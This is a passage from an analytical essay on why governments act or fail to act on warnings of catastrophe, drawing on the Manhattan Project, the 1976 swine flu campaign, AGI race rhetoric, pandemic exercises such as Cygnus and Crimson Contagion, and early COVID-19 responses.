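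Politicians who like long-term projects may persuade themselves that voters do too. But if the misreading is real, a poll of a legislator's own constituents could achieve more than another briefing on the danger. Short, one of the researchers behind the governor experiment, goes further and tells officials who assume that voters will not reward them, or may punish them, that "you are wrong", according to Georgia Tech. He has good evidence that a well-explained project would not cause a backlash. It is less certain that voters would reward officials for one, since Healy and Malhotra looked for such a reward in five presidential elections and did not find it.

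### When nobody has the job

An official who expects plenty of credit may still be unable to act. The American cities that tested new letters mostly kept them where sending a letter was already someone's job, and new dangers rarely fall within anyone's existing job. The Cipher Brief article describes a gap between analysts, who finish their work when they give a warning, and the policymakers who have to make a decision. No single office has the authority to turn a warning into a decision. Responsibility for a solar storm could be split between an energy ministry that oversees the grid, a science ministry that pays for the forecasts and an interior ministry that holds the emergency powers, and each could reasonably think that another was dealing with it.

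Urgent problems also draw governments' attention away from things that might never happen. In conflict prevention, Monnier and colleagues observe that existing crises leave governments less willing and less able to help places that face only abstract "risks". US federal spending on preparing for natural disasters, again excluding the fire department grants, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to the new priority given to terrorism after September 11. The government was therefore doing less to prepare for floods in the years before Hurricane Katrina, which struck in 2005.

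Governments also lose knowledge when officials leave. When an official who was persuaded by a briefing moves to another post, the successor inherits the file but has little time to read it. A change of government can end a whole programme. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the same day as an earthquake near Seattle. The programme got some credit for limiting the damage. Work on the New Orleans levees spanned eight presidencies, and a lapse of interest during any of them could delay it.

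Many warnings reach people who have little power to act on them, such as the British backbenchers whom ControlAI briefs. But warning someone powerful does not guarantee action either. On 6 August 2001, President George W. Bush's daily intelligence briefing warned that Osama bin Laden wanted to attack inside the United States, five weeks before al-Qaeda did. A writer in The Cipher Brief lists the briefing among the warnings that were right and changed nothing.

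Criticism of the people who read the August 2001 briefing is a little unfair, because it gave no date, described no specific plot and recommended no action. Even a president who fully believed it would have needed someone to work out what to do, and responsibility was divided between the CIA, which worked mainly abroad, the FBI, which worked at home, and the bodies in charge of airports and borders. The government also had little incentive to act, since stricter airport checks that August would have annoyed millions of passengers, and few people would ever have known if the checks had stopped the attack. After 11 September, the government spent heavily on airport security, which Healy and Malhotra point out is a form of prevention that voters can see.

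Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a better test because the warning was much clearer. American intelligence identified the likely invasion and its timing, and officials made much of it public. But the heaviest sanctions and most of the weapons for Ukraine came only after Russian forces had crossed the border. The Cipher Brief's writer, who by then ran a large company's intelligence team, says the team made the same forecast and the company moved its people in time. The writer is describing their own success, and the company had a much easier task. It could move its staff on its own authority, and a false alarm would have done it little harm. Governments had to get allies to agree, and they had some reason to hold sanctions back, since sanctions are a weaker deterrent once imposed.

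The same writer recommends making a specific post responsible for turning warnings into action, and having decision-makers rehearse the choice before a crisis. These changes cost little, and a ministry could make them without waiting for voters to take an interest. It would be harder to protect officials who act sensibly on a warning that turns out to be false. Senior leaders would have to defend them in public when the only visible result was the money they had spent.

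## The view that raising the alarm can do harm

Some critics worry more about warnings that governments act on than about ignored ones, which leave a country no worse prepared than before. A government that hears a technology will be powerful may hurry to build it. It may also take expensive measures against a threat that never comes, and after a few false alarms people may stop paying attention. In the AI debate, some critics also say that talk of AGI serves the companies trying to build it, while others fear that it will frighten politicians into passing rules that block useful products.

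### From Einstein's letter to the atomic bomb

On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped him write. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium could almost certainly be achieved soon, and that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable, though much less certain. Such a bomb might destroy a whole port, he wrote, but might be too heavy for an aircraft. He believed Germany was supporting this research and urged the American government to do the same.

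Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, could not present the letter until 11 October, after Germany had invaded Poland. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next day, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*. Roosevelt set up a committee. At its first meeting, an army officer who doubted that a bomb was possible agreed to spend $6,000 on materials for an experiment.

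Physicists in Britain then supplied technical detail that Einstein's letter lacked. In 1940, two refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. A British committee codenamed MAUD built on their work, and Vannevar Bush, who led America's wartime science, received its draft report in July 1941. The committee estimated that 10 kilograms would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence to these plans and to the scientists' high standing in Washington.

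Even this message almost didn't get through. The British had been sending their findings to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, and had heard almost nothing back. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* recounts that the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in late August to find out why, and discovered that Briggs had put the papers in his safe.

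When Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, the president told him to move as fast as possible on research but not to start production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two months later. Roosevelt did not approve full-scale plants until 28 December 1942, nearly three and a half years after Einstein signed the letter, and the government spent more than $2 billion on the project. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* concludes that "no single decision" created it.

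Szilard had good reason to fear that Germany would build the bomb first, because German scientists had discovered fission. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme, so the United States had no competitor by the time Roosevelt gave his final approval. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. According to the Department of Energy's account, British discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the bomb. A warning about Germany may therefore have helped to bring the Soviet Union into the race.

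Einstein's letter deserves only part of the blame. On its own, it led to a committee and $6,000 in funding. Large-scale funding followed the MAUD report and America's entry into the war, and the report would probably have reached Washington even if Einstein had never written, since it rested on work that Frisch and Peierls did in Britain. The MAUD report was also more of a plan than a warning, as it described the bomb's design and weight and said when it could be ready. The story is therefore better evidence that governments race to build a weapon when credible experts tell them it will work than that they race when somebody raises the alarm.

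### Race talk in Washington

In its 2024 *Recommendations*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the American government, asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". *Against racing to AGI*, a critique of this approach, notes that the administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

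In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science. His order, published in the Federal Register, describes a "race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. By July 2026, more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to it, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). In September 2026, Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Democrats use similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China" and argues that both parties now judge regulation by whether it would slow America down.

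Much of this talk concerns AI in general, and a government can want better AI for its laboratories without racing to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They point out that the US government has even allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China. China also does not appear, at least in public, to be racing to superintelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and industry experts at the US Capitol, where speakers said that China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. Several thought that competition between companies was driving the pace more than governments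 were.

Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could still start one, because China may feel compelled to join in. A race would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate.

It is hard to tell how much warnings about AI have contributed to this. Most of the politicians talk about economic and military advantage, which they would want even without warnings of human extinction. But the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the danger as an argument for racing. He wrote in 2024 that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and that America needed a healthy lead so that it could slow down and make the technology safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that his essay has been influential in Washington. Rendall and colleagues reply that a lead helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and that the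 Trump administration has shown little concern for safety. Aschenbrenner reasoned much as Szilard did in 1939, that because the technology is so dangerous, his own side should get it first.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

Early in 1976 a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One soldier died, and blood tests suggested that about 230 had caught it. Scientists thought the virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed roughly 675,000 Americans. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population and asked Congress for $135 million.

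Vaccination began on 1 October, although the virus had not caused an outbreak anywhere else and never did. Doctors then began reporting that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population.

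*Guillain-Barré Syndrome Following Vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (Schonberger and colleagues, 1979) reported 1,098 cases of the syndrome that began between October 1976 and January 1977. Of these patients, 532 had recently been vaccinated. Some of them would have fallen ill anyway, and the paper estimated the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 extra cases. In 2004 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, found that the evidence favoured a causal link.

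The campaign may have been justified. If there was even a 1% chance of a repeat of 1918, the expected loss was about 6,750 lives, far more than the vaccine's harm. David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control at the time and lost his job afterwards, defended the decision with J. Donald Millar in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little.

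Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, whom the next health secretary asked to investigate, made a more useful criticism in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They thought officials had decided too much too soon and had not planned how they might reconsider. The government had to order the vaccine in March because making it takes months, but it did not yet have to decide to inject everyone. It could have stored the vaccine and agreed on a trigger for using it, such as an outbreak in a second place. It would then have been ready for a pandemic without harming anyone if none came. Sencer's argument justifies buying the vaccine, but it is a weaker defence of using it in October, after months without another outbreak.

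Overreaction of this kind may be rare, since Hansen and Tickner found few other false alarms among the cases they collected.

### Do people stop listening?

Researchers call the loss of trust after false alarms the "cry wolf" effect, and the best evidence for it comes from tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied a period when about three-quarters of American tornado warnings were false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But residents had little idea how many false alarms their county had, so distrust may not be the whole explanation.

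Other studies find a smaller effect or none. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter surveyed people in South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders but struck North Carolina instead. False alarms had little influence on whether people decided to leave. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked participants in a laboratory experiment whether to treat roads against ice. Frequent false alarms made participants somewhat less willing to follow the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than modestly reducing the number of false alarms did.

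The effect therefore seems real but modest, at least for the public's response to weather warnings. Ministers deciding about rare catastrophes are in a different position, and most of the evidence about them comes from single cases. In the spring of 1973 Israel's army prepared for an Egyptian attack that did not come. Its head of military intelligence had thought war unlikely, and because he was right, Israel's leaders trusted him more in October, when he said the same thing and was wrong. The false alarm did not make them dismiss warnings in general.

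People who warn about AI can lose credibility, especially if they give dates. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and sceptics still quote him. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance loses much less credibility if it doesn't happen.

### Whom talk of AGI helps

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, argues that the promise of AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". It says companies use this promise to attract investment and justify their data centres' energy use, while governments use it as an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI already causes. The institute believes that warnings of extinction often have the same effect, because they present flawed systems as all-powerful and encourage the idea that America must keep them from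 China. It says these warnings also draw attention away from nurses, parents and other people who know how AI affects their work and lives. It cites as a precedent the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars on AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and failed to meet its goals.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has almost the opposite fear. His *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios* argues that "fear-driven rhetoric" may lead politicians to stall AI that would improve people's lives. He objects to an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy because it would treat AI like a nuclear weapon before anyone knows whether AGI is possible. He compares the danger to an invasion by hostile aliens, which is also hypothetical and potentially catastrophic but does not paralyse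 space policy. He instead proposes an institute to agree on the signs of AGI, test for them and decide what researchers should do if they found it.

These critics cannot both be right about the main effect of the warnings, although each could be right about particular policies. So far, fear of losing to China seems to have shaped policy in Washington more than fear of AI has. Companies also use the race to serve their own interests. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI has opposed some copyright rules by arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. This example supports the AI Now Institute's claim about the industry, but it mostly concerns talk of beating China, and a company gains much less from a campaign to ban its main product.

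Those who warn also reply that many of them have no stake in the industry. Rendall and colleagues say this of many who signed the 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too, so suspicion of the industry's motives is reasonable, but their signatures do not make the independent experts wrong. The AI Now Institute's doubts about the technology have also become less convincing. It cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, but AI agents have since taken on what Rendall and colleagues call a crucial role in AI engineering.

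Castro's comparison with aliens is flawed because, unlike the arrival of aliens, AGI is something people are spending billions of dollars to bring about. Still, his institute would set a trigger and write part of a contingency plan, as many campaigners want. The participants at the Capitol meeting similarly argued for "no-regrets" measures, such as exercises and better testing by government, which would be worthwhile whether AGI came soon, late or never.

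### Prizes and defences

A warning risks starting a race when it describes something that a government would like to own. Warning an energy ministry about solar storms cannot start a race, because nobody can build one, and the obvious response is to buy transformers. A warning about a weapon is riskier. *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (Cullison, 2004) describes a 1999 memo in which an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Telling a government that "whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world" similarly gives it a reason to build the technology, even if the speaker means it as a reason to stop. Telling it that "a company could lose control of its AI, and no official has the power to shut it down" instead points out a gap in its powers that it can fill.

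The swine flu objection applies mainly to warnings that call for costly or hard-to-reverse action before the danger is clear, and the cry-wolf objection to those that are frequent, confident and tied to a date. The AI Now Institute's complaint applies most to people who describe how powerful AI will become without asking for any limit on the companies. Campaigners who want a ban avoid that complaint but are open to Castro's, because a ban would give up a great deal if the danger proved imaginary.

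Choosing the right message does not remove the risk entirely. Campaigners can hardly explain why superintelligence needs controls without also explaining how powerful it would be, and a president may remember only the part about power.

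## What governments knew and had planned before COVID-19

By 2020, British and American officials had heard many warnings about natural pandemics, which give governments nothing to race each other for. Pandemic influenza had been the top risk in Britain's risk assessments since 2005. On Matt Hancock's first day as health secretary, in July 2018, his officials told him in a note that a pandemic had a 3% chance of starting in any given year and could kill 750,000 people in a reasonable worst case. A 3% chance each year comes to about 14% over a five-year parliament. The officials added that the department had contingency plans and was keeping them up to date. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report from the public inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19, quotes their note.

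In the United States, President George W. Bush published a national strategy for pandemic influenza in November 2005 and asked Congress for $7.1 billion to carry it out. By January 2018, federal officials were on the second version of a Pandemic Crisis Action Plan. Both governments had believed the warning, ranked the risk highly and written plans. Each then held a large exercise that showed much was still missing from its preparations.

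### Exercise Cygnus

From 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people acted out the seventh week of an influenza pandemic in Britain. They came from central government, the devolved governments, the health service, eight local emergency-planning forums and six prisons. In the scenario, the virus would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers built the exercise around four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

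The evaluators thought that Britain's command structures were sound, but they concluded in their report, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that deal with the dead could not expand enough. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which had little room for them. Some participants relied on memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans.

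The evaluators drew 22 detailed lessons. In February 2017 a committee of ministers and officials, attended by the prime minister, Theresa May, ordered a programme of work and agreed to consider several bolder ideas, such as asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home. Hallett found that nobody at the meeting mentioned the evaluators' main conclusion. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took over the work, and by January 2020 it had got this far:

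| Task | State in January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Emergency legislation | Draft bill written |
| Managing a very large number of deaths | Partly done |
| Extra capacity in hospitals and social care | Unfinished |
| Review of the national pandemic strategy | Unfinished |
| Keeping non-essential workers at home | Missing from the board's work plan |
| Planning for several kinds of pandemic | Missing from the board's work plan |
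| More radical ways to slow the spread | Missing from the board's work plan |

The programme was two years behind schedule. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the committee that had ordered the work did not meet after February 2017. Staff shortages and Operation Yellowhammer were both partly to blame. Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, took officials away from pandemic work in all four nations. It is understandable that officials put it first, since a no-deal exit had a set date, unlike a pandemic.

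The Department of Health and Social Care gives a more favourable account in *Annex A*, a note released with the exercise report. It states that the government accepted every recommendation and that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". This doesn't strictly contradict Hallett, since the department could have worked on the actions for three years without finishing them.

Cygnus did lead to a draft bill, which became the basis of the emergency law that Parliament rushed through in March 2020, according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*. A few officials could write a bill without much money, but adding hospital and care capacity would have taken years of spending.

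Many people who could have used the findings never saw them. Only 8 of the 42 local forums took part in the exercise. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only after another body took legal action in 2020. Private care home providers could not learn from the report either. PoliticsHome quotes a former senior government source who said there was reluctance to publish it because "frankly it would terrify people".

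### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, took place from 13 to 16 August 2019, less than five months before China reported the first cluster of COVID-19 cases. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of H7N9 influenza in China and flew home with it, and doctors found the first American case in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days after that case was found, when forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. The participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals.

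The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which ran the exercise, describes three main failures. Existing plans put HHS in charge of the response to a pandemic, but it had no power to give other departments tasks and no money to pay them. FEMA could do both after a hurricane, but the law did not clearly let it do so in a pandemic. Participants were also unsure which of the two agencies was leading. Both sent the White House briefings, which contained different information, and staff had to copy requests by hand from one agency's computer system to the other's.

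HHS also lacked money. It estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as scientists identified the virus, mainly for vaccines and supplies, but an emergency request to Congress can take more than two months, during which other countries would be buying the same goods. The third failure was that the United States could not make enough masks, syringes, needles or vaccine ingredients, and HHS expected foreign governments to keep their own stocks for their own citizens. States did not know whom to ask for equipment, and many of their requests went unanswered.

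HHS recommended a standing fund of $10 billion, clear legal powers for whichever department leads, more domestic manufacturing, and a plan for sharing out scarce supplies. Officials had a draft of the report in October 2019. The final version is dated January 2020, though its covering message is dated 9 December. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. The president had signed an order in September 2019 to modernise vaccine production, but it concerned influenza.

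Nobody could fairly be expected to build a mask factory or obtain $10 billion from Congress in five months, but HHS had known about some of these problems for much longer. It designed the exercise because swine flu, Ebola and Zika had already shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies that FEMA does not lead. Few people outside government saw the report. Readers had to lock it away when they were not using it, and HHS released it to the public only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

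Both exercises were good at finding weaknesses. Someone who had read the American report in January 2020 would have known to expect a shortage of masks and arguments over who was in charge. But neither exercise came with funding or with anyone who had the power to make departments fix the problems it found.

### What a plan for influenza left out

Hallett's best-known conclusion is that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The 2019 risk assessment had two main scenarios for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people, and a new disease that would infect about 2,000 people and kill 200. COVID-19 fell between the two. It was a new disease, but it had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain by June 2023.

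The assessors had based the second scenario on SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, and assumed that simple contact tracing would stop it. The scientists who advised them had warned that they could not estimate how likely or serious a larger outbreak would be. Planners therefore prepared for small outbreaks of new diseases. England had four specialist centres for dangerous airborne infections, with two beds each. Successive risk assessments said that the health department had a national plan for SARS, but when the inquiry asked for a plan covering the whole country, the government could not produce one.

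Britain's only pandemic strategy, the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die, or about 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. It also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so it aimed to treat the sick, keep services running and "cope with" as many as 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks.

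These assumptions shaped what the government bought. It stocked up on antiviral drugs, which reduce the severity of influenza but don't work against a coronavirus. It also stockpiled protective equipment, but had no gowns when COVID-19 arrived, although its advisers had recommended buying them in June 2019. More importantly, a government that expects a virus to infect everyone has little reason to invest in stopping it. Public Health England, the agency responsible for disease control, never planned to test or trace contacts on a mass scale. The Treasury had no plan for supporting people who had to stay at home for months, and nobody had decided when a lockdown might be justified.

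Hancock told the inquiry that assuming nobody could stop the virus did more harm than using influenza as the model. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he had inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for leaving it unchanged for 18 months. But several scientists partly supported his view. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, the statistician Thomas House said that the claim "we prepared for flu not COVID" made little sense to him. Another scientist said the plans were just as unsuitable for influenza, because they ignored the option of holding back the virus while companies made a vaccine.

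Planning for flu does not fully explain why Britain failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. A table of past epidemics in Hallett's report, compiled from research available before 2020, lists infection without symptoms as widespread in all five influenza pandemics since 1918, but not in SARS. Anyone seriously trying to stop an influenza pandemic would therefore have faced the same problem.

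Some of the criticism benefits from hindsight. Two of the inquiry's own experts said nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agreed. The official who ran the risk assessments said her team lacked the staff to plan for many different pandemics. But documents from long before 2020 contain much of the same criticism. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote that another outbreak like SARS might not be controllable and that Britain needed more laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. Because he described a danger and said what to do about it, his article counts as a warning even by the strict test Meyer and colleagues applied to Rwanda.

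Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, raised the problem too. In October 2013 he wrote to the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment well to handle emergencies but only unevenly to prevent them. He repeated this to officials twice the following year and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

### Confidence and the preparedness index

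In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic, a belief Hallett called "dangerously mistaken" in her statement on the *Module 1 Report*. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 had turned out to be mild, which gave Britain a false sense of security, according to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Ministers also took comfort from having plans and committees. Hancock said he found it "reassuring" to hear about Cygnus and the board set up to act on it, but the board then went a year without meeting.

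Such confidence can delay a response in two ways. Before an emergency, it removes the pressure to finish the work. Officials said in November 2018 that the 2011 strategy needed a "refresh", and they were still saying so a year later. Hallett writes that if someone had asked in 2019 what Britain was prepared for, the only honest answer would have been "prepared to implement the 2011 Strategy". Once an emergency begins, leaders who think they have a plan lose time discovering that it won't work. The government soon abandoned the 2011 strategy and had to build mass testing and contact tracing from scratch. Nobody can say how many days Britain lost this way, since less confident ministers might also have hesitated.

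The 2019 Global Health Security Index also rated the United States and Britain as the best prepared of 195 countries, with scores of 83.5 and 77.9 out of 100. The average was only 40.2. South Korea ranked ninth and New Zealand 35th, while Taiwan was not included. The researchers relied on public documents, so a country could earn credit for publishing a plan even if the plan rested on poor assumptions. They could not have marked Britain down for the weaknesses Cygnus revealed, because the government had not published them.

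After correcting for unrecorded deaths and for age, Ledesma and colleagues (2023) overturned the early finding that high-scoring countries fared no better against COVID-19. To see how much these corrections can matter, suppose a virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. It reaches two countries of 10 million people each, and the younger country is much worse at controlling it.

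| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Share of each age group infected | 10% | 20% |
| Deaths recorded | 10,800 | about 2,000 |
| Actual deaths | 10,800 | 5,920 |
| Deaths if both populations were as old as the first | 10,800 | 21,600 |

The country with the older population records every death, while the one with the younger population records only a third. The older country's recorded death rate is more than five times as high as the younger one's. When all deaths are counted, it is less than twice as high. After adjusting for age, the older country's death rate is half the younger one's, which is consistent with its having half as many infections. Rich countries tend to have old populations, good death records and high scores on the preparedness index, so the raw figures made preparedness look useless or even harmful.

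The corrected result holds across many countries, but individual countries can depart far from it. The United States had the highest score, yet suffered far more deaths than most other rich countries. The result doesn't prove that the plans and laboratories behind the scores saved lives, because countries with high scores tend to have effective governments that might have coped well without them.

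### What Taiwan and South Korea changed

Taiwan and South Korea prepared after earlier outbreaks had gone badly. During the SARS epidemic in 2003, Taipei authorities abruptly sealed off a hospital with more than 1,000 people inside. Taiwan then rewrote its communicable disease law and in 2004 opened a national command centre, where a single commander could direct several ministries. It used these arrangements early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, the day news of the outbreak in Wuhan spread abroad, inspectors began boarding flights from the city to look for sick passengers. The government activated its epidemic command on 20 January, the day before it confirmed its first case.

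South Korea's lesson came in 2015, when one traveller brought home MERS, another coronavirus disease, from the Middle East. The virus spread through hospitals and killed 38 people. The government refused for more than two weeks to name the hospitals, which made people angry and left patients unaware that they were at risk. Afterwards South Korea made three important changes:

- **Law:** Investigators gained the power to obtain an infected person's phone location and card payments, and the government had to publish where patients had been.
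- **Testing:** Regulators could approve a new test within days or weeks during an emergency. Hallett adds that the country built up a network of public and private laboratories.
- **Command:** The head of the disease control agency rose to the rank of vice-minister, and the agency opened an emergency centre that operated around the clock.

On 17 December 2019, South Korean disease experts held a small exercise about a family who returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia, and worked out how they would test for an unknown coronavirus. On 27 January, when the country had four confirmed cases, officials asked medical companies to develop tests. Regulators approved the first one on 4 February. The US exercise Crimson Contagion was far larger, but the South Korean experts had a much better chance of using what they learned, because their country already had the laws, laboratories and companies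 in place.

### Experience, or something else?

Taiwan and South Korea had other advantages. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could screen almost everyone who arrived. Both had good health systems and industries that could make masks or tests. Most people in both were willing to wear masks. Taiwan also had political reasons to distrust early reassurances from Beijing, and it was not a member of the World Health Organization, so it was used to making its own judgements.

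None of these explanations is enough on its own. Britain is also mostly an island, but it had no framework for deciding when to use border controls. Britain and the United States were both rich and had strong medical industries. Trust is harder to assess, because people may trust a government more when they see it acting competently.

The best evidence that experience helps comes from comparing South Korea in 2015 and 2020. It handled MERS badly in 2015 and the first months of COVID-19 well, and in 2020 it used powers that it had created between the two outbreaks. Its borders were the same in both years, and its wealth and industry were much the same, so they cannot explain the improvement. The comparison isn't perfect, because MERS spreads mainly in hospitals and is easier to contain once doctors know about it.

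Experience of an outbreak does not always help. Swine flu taught British officials that their approach worked. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, which founded a national public health agency in response, but Canada's auditor general found in 2021 that the agency had not been adequately prepared for COVID-19. New Zealand had barely encountered SARS but controlled COVID-19 very well in 2020. Bechtel and Mannino found that Americans who had lived through disasters wanted no more preparation than others, which also suggests that suffering alone changes little. Taiwan and South Korea did unusually well because they responded to their failures with new laws and institutions within a year or two, while people still cared.

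Britain had a chance to learn from South Korea's MERS outbreak without having one itself. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, English health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 cases with 650 contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had responded and discussed its quarantine of about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, and a briefing paper on South Korea.

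According to Hallett, the health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them but did not finish the South Korean paper or the work on quarantine. It also paused a separate study of quarantine in East Asia to reduce its workload. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that understanding more fully how Asian countries responded might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

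## What reacting late cost in 2020, and what it achieved

On 30 December 2019, the health authority in Wuhan sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia. By the end of the next day, the World Health Organization (WHO) had learned of the outbreak by three routes, one of them an email from Taiwan. Disease monitors had noticed the outbreak almost at once, but most governments took about ten more weeks to do much about it.

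### From Wuhan to lockdown

The dates below come mainly from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. WHO's member states requested the first review, and the second covers the decisions of Britain's four governments.

| Date | What was known | What the British government did |
|---|---|---|
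| 5 January 2020 | 44 cases in Wuhan; WHO alerted every government | No public measures |
| 20–23 January | China confirmed that people were infecting each other, then sealed off Wuhan with 830 cases and 25 deaths reported | Its scientific advisory group, SAGE, met for the first time |
| 30 January | 98 cases in 18 countries outside China; WHO declared an international emergency | Confirmed Britain's first cases the next day |
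| Mid-February | The virus had reached more than 20 countries | Held crisis meetings chaired by Matt Hancock, the health secretary, not by the prime minister |
| 2 March | Italy had sealed off towns in the north | Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired a crisis meeting on the virus for the first time |
| 11–13 March | 118,000 cases in 114 countries; Britain had several times more cases than officials had thought | Asked people with a new cough or fever to stay at home |
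| 16 March | Cases were doubling about every three days | Asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact |
| 23 March | Most of Europe had already locked down | Ordered people to stay at home |

Some scientists were alarmed much earlier than ministers. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that around 8 January he read a report from Wuhan's health authority that seemed to contain evidence of a pandemic already under way. He contacted Jeremy Farrar, who ran the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity. SAGE met as a precaution on 22 January, so ministers had access to scientific advice two months before the lockdown (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's second report). But Johnson did not chair a crisis meeting until March (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes*).

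In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". All four British governments knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population. If one infected person in a hundred died, that would mean more than 500,000 deaths. Ministers took false comfort from assurances that the country was well prepared. The country also had very few tests. In most countries, health officials at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently come from Wuhan. This could find cases only among travellers, so a government might conclude that the virus was not spreading at home.

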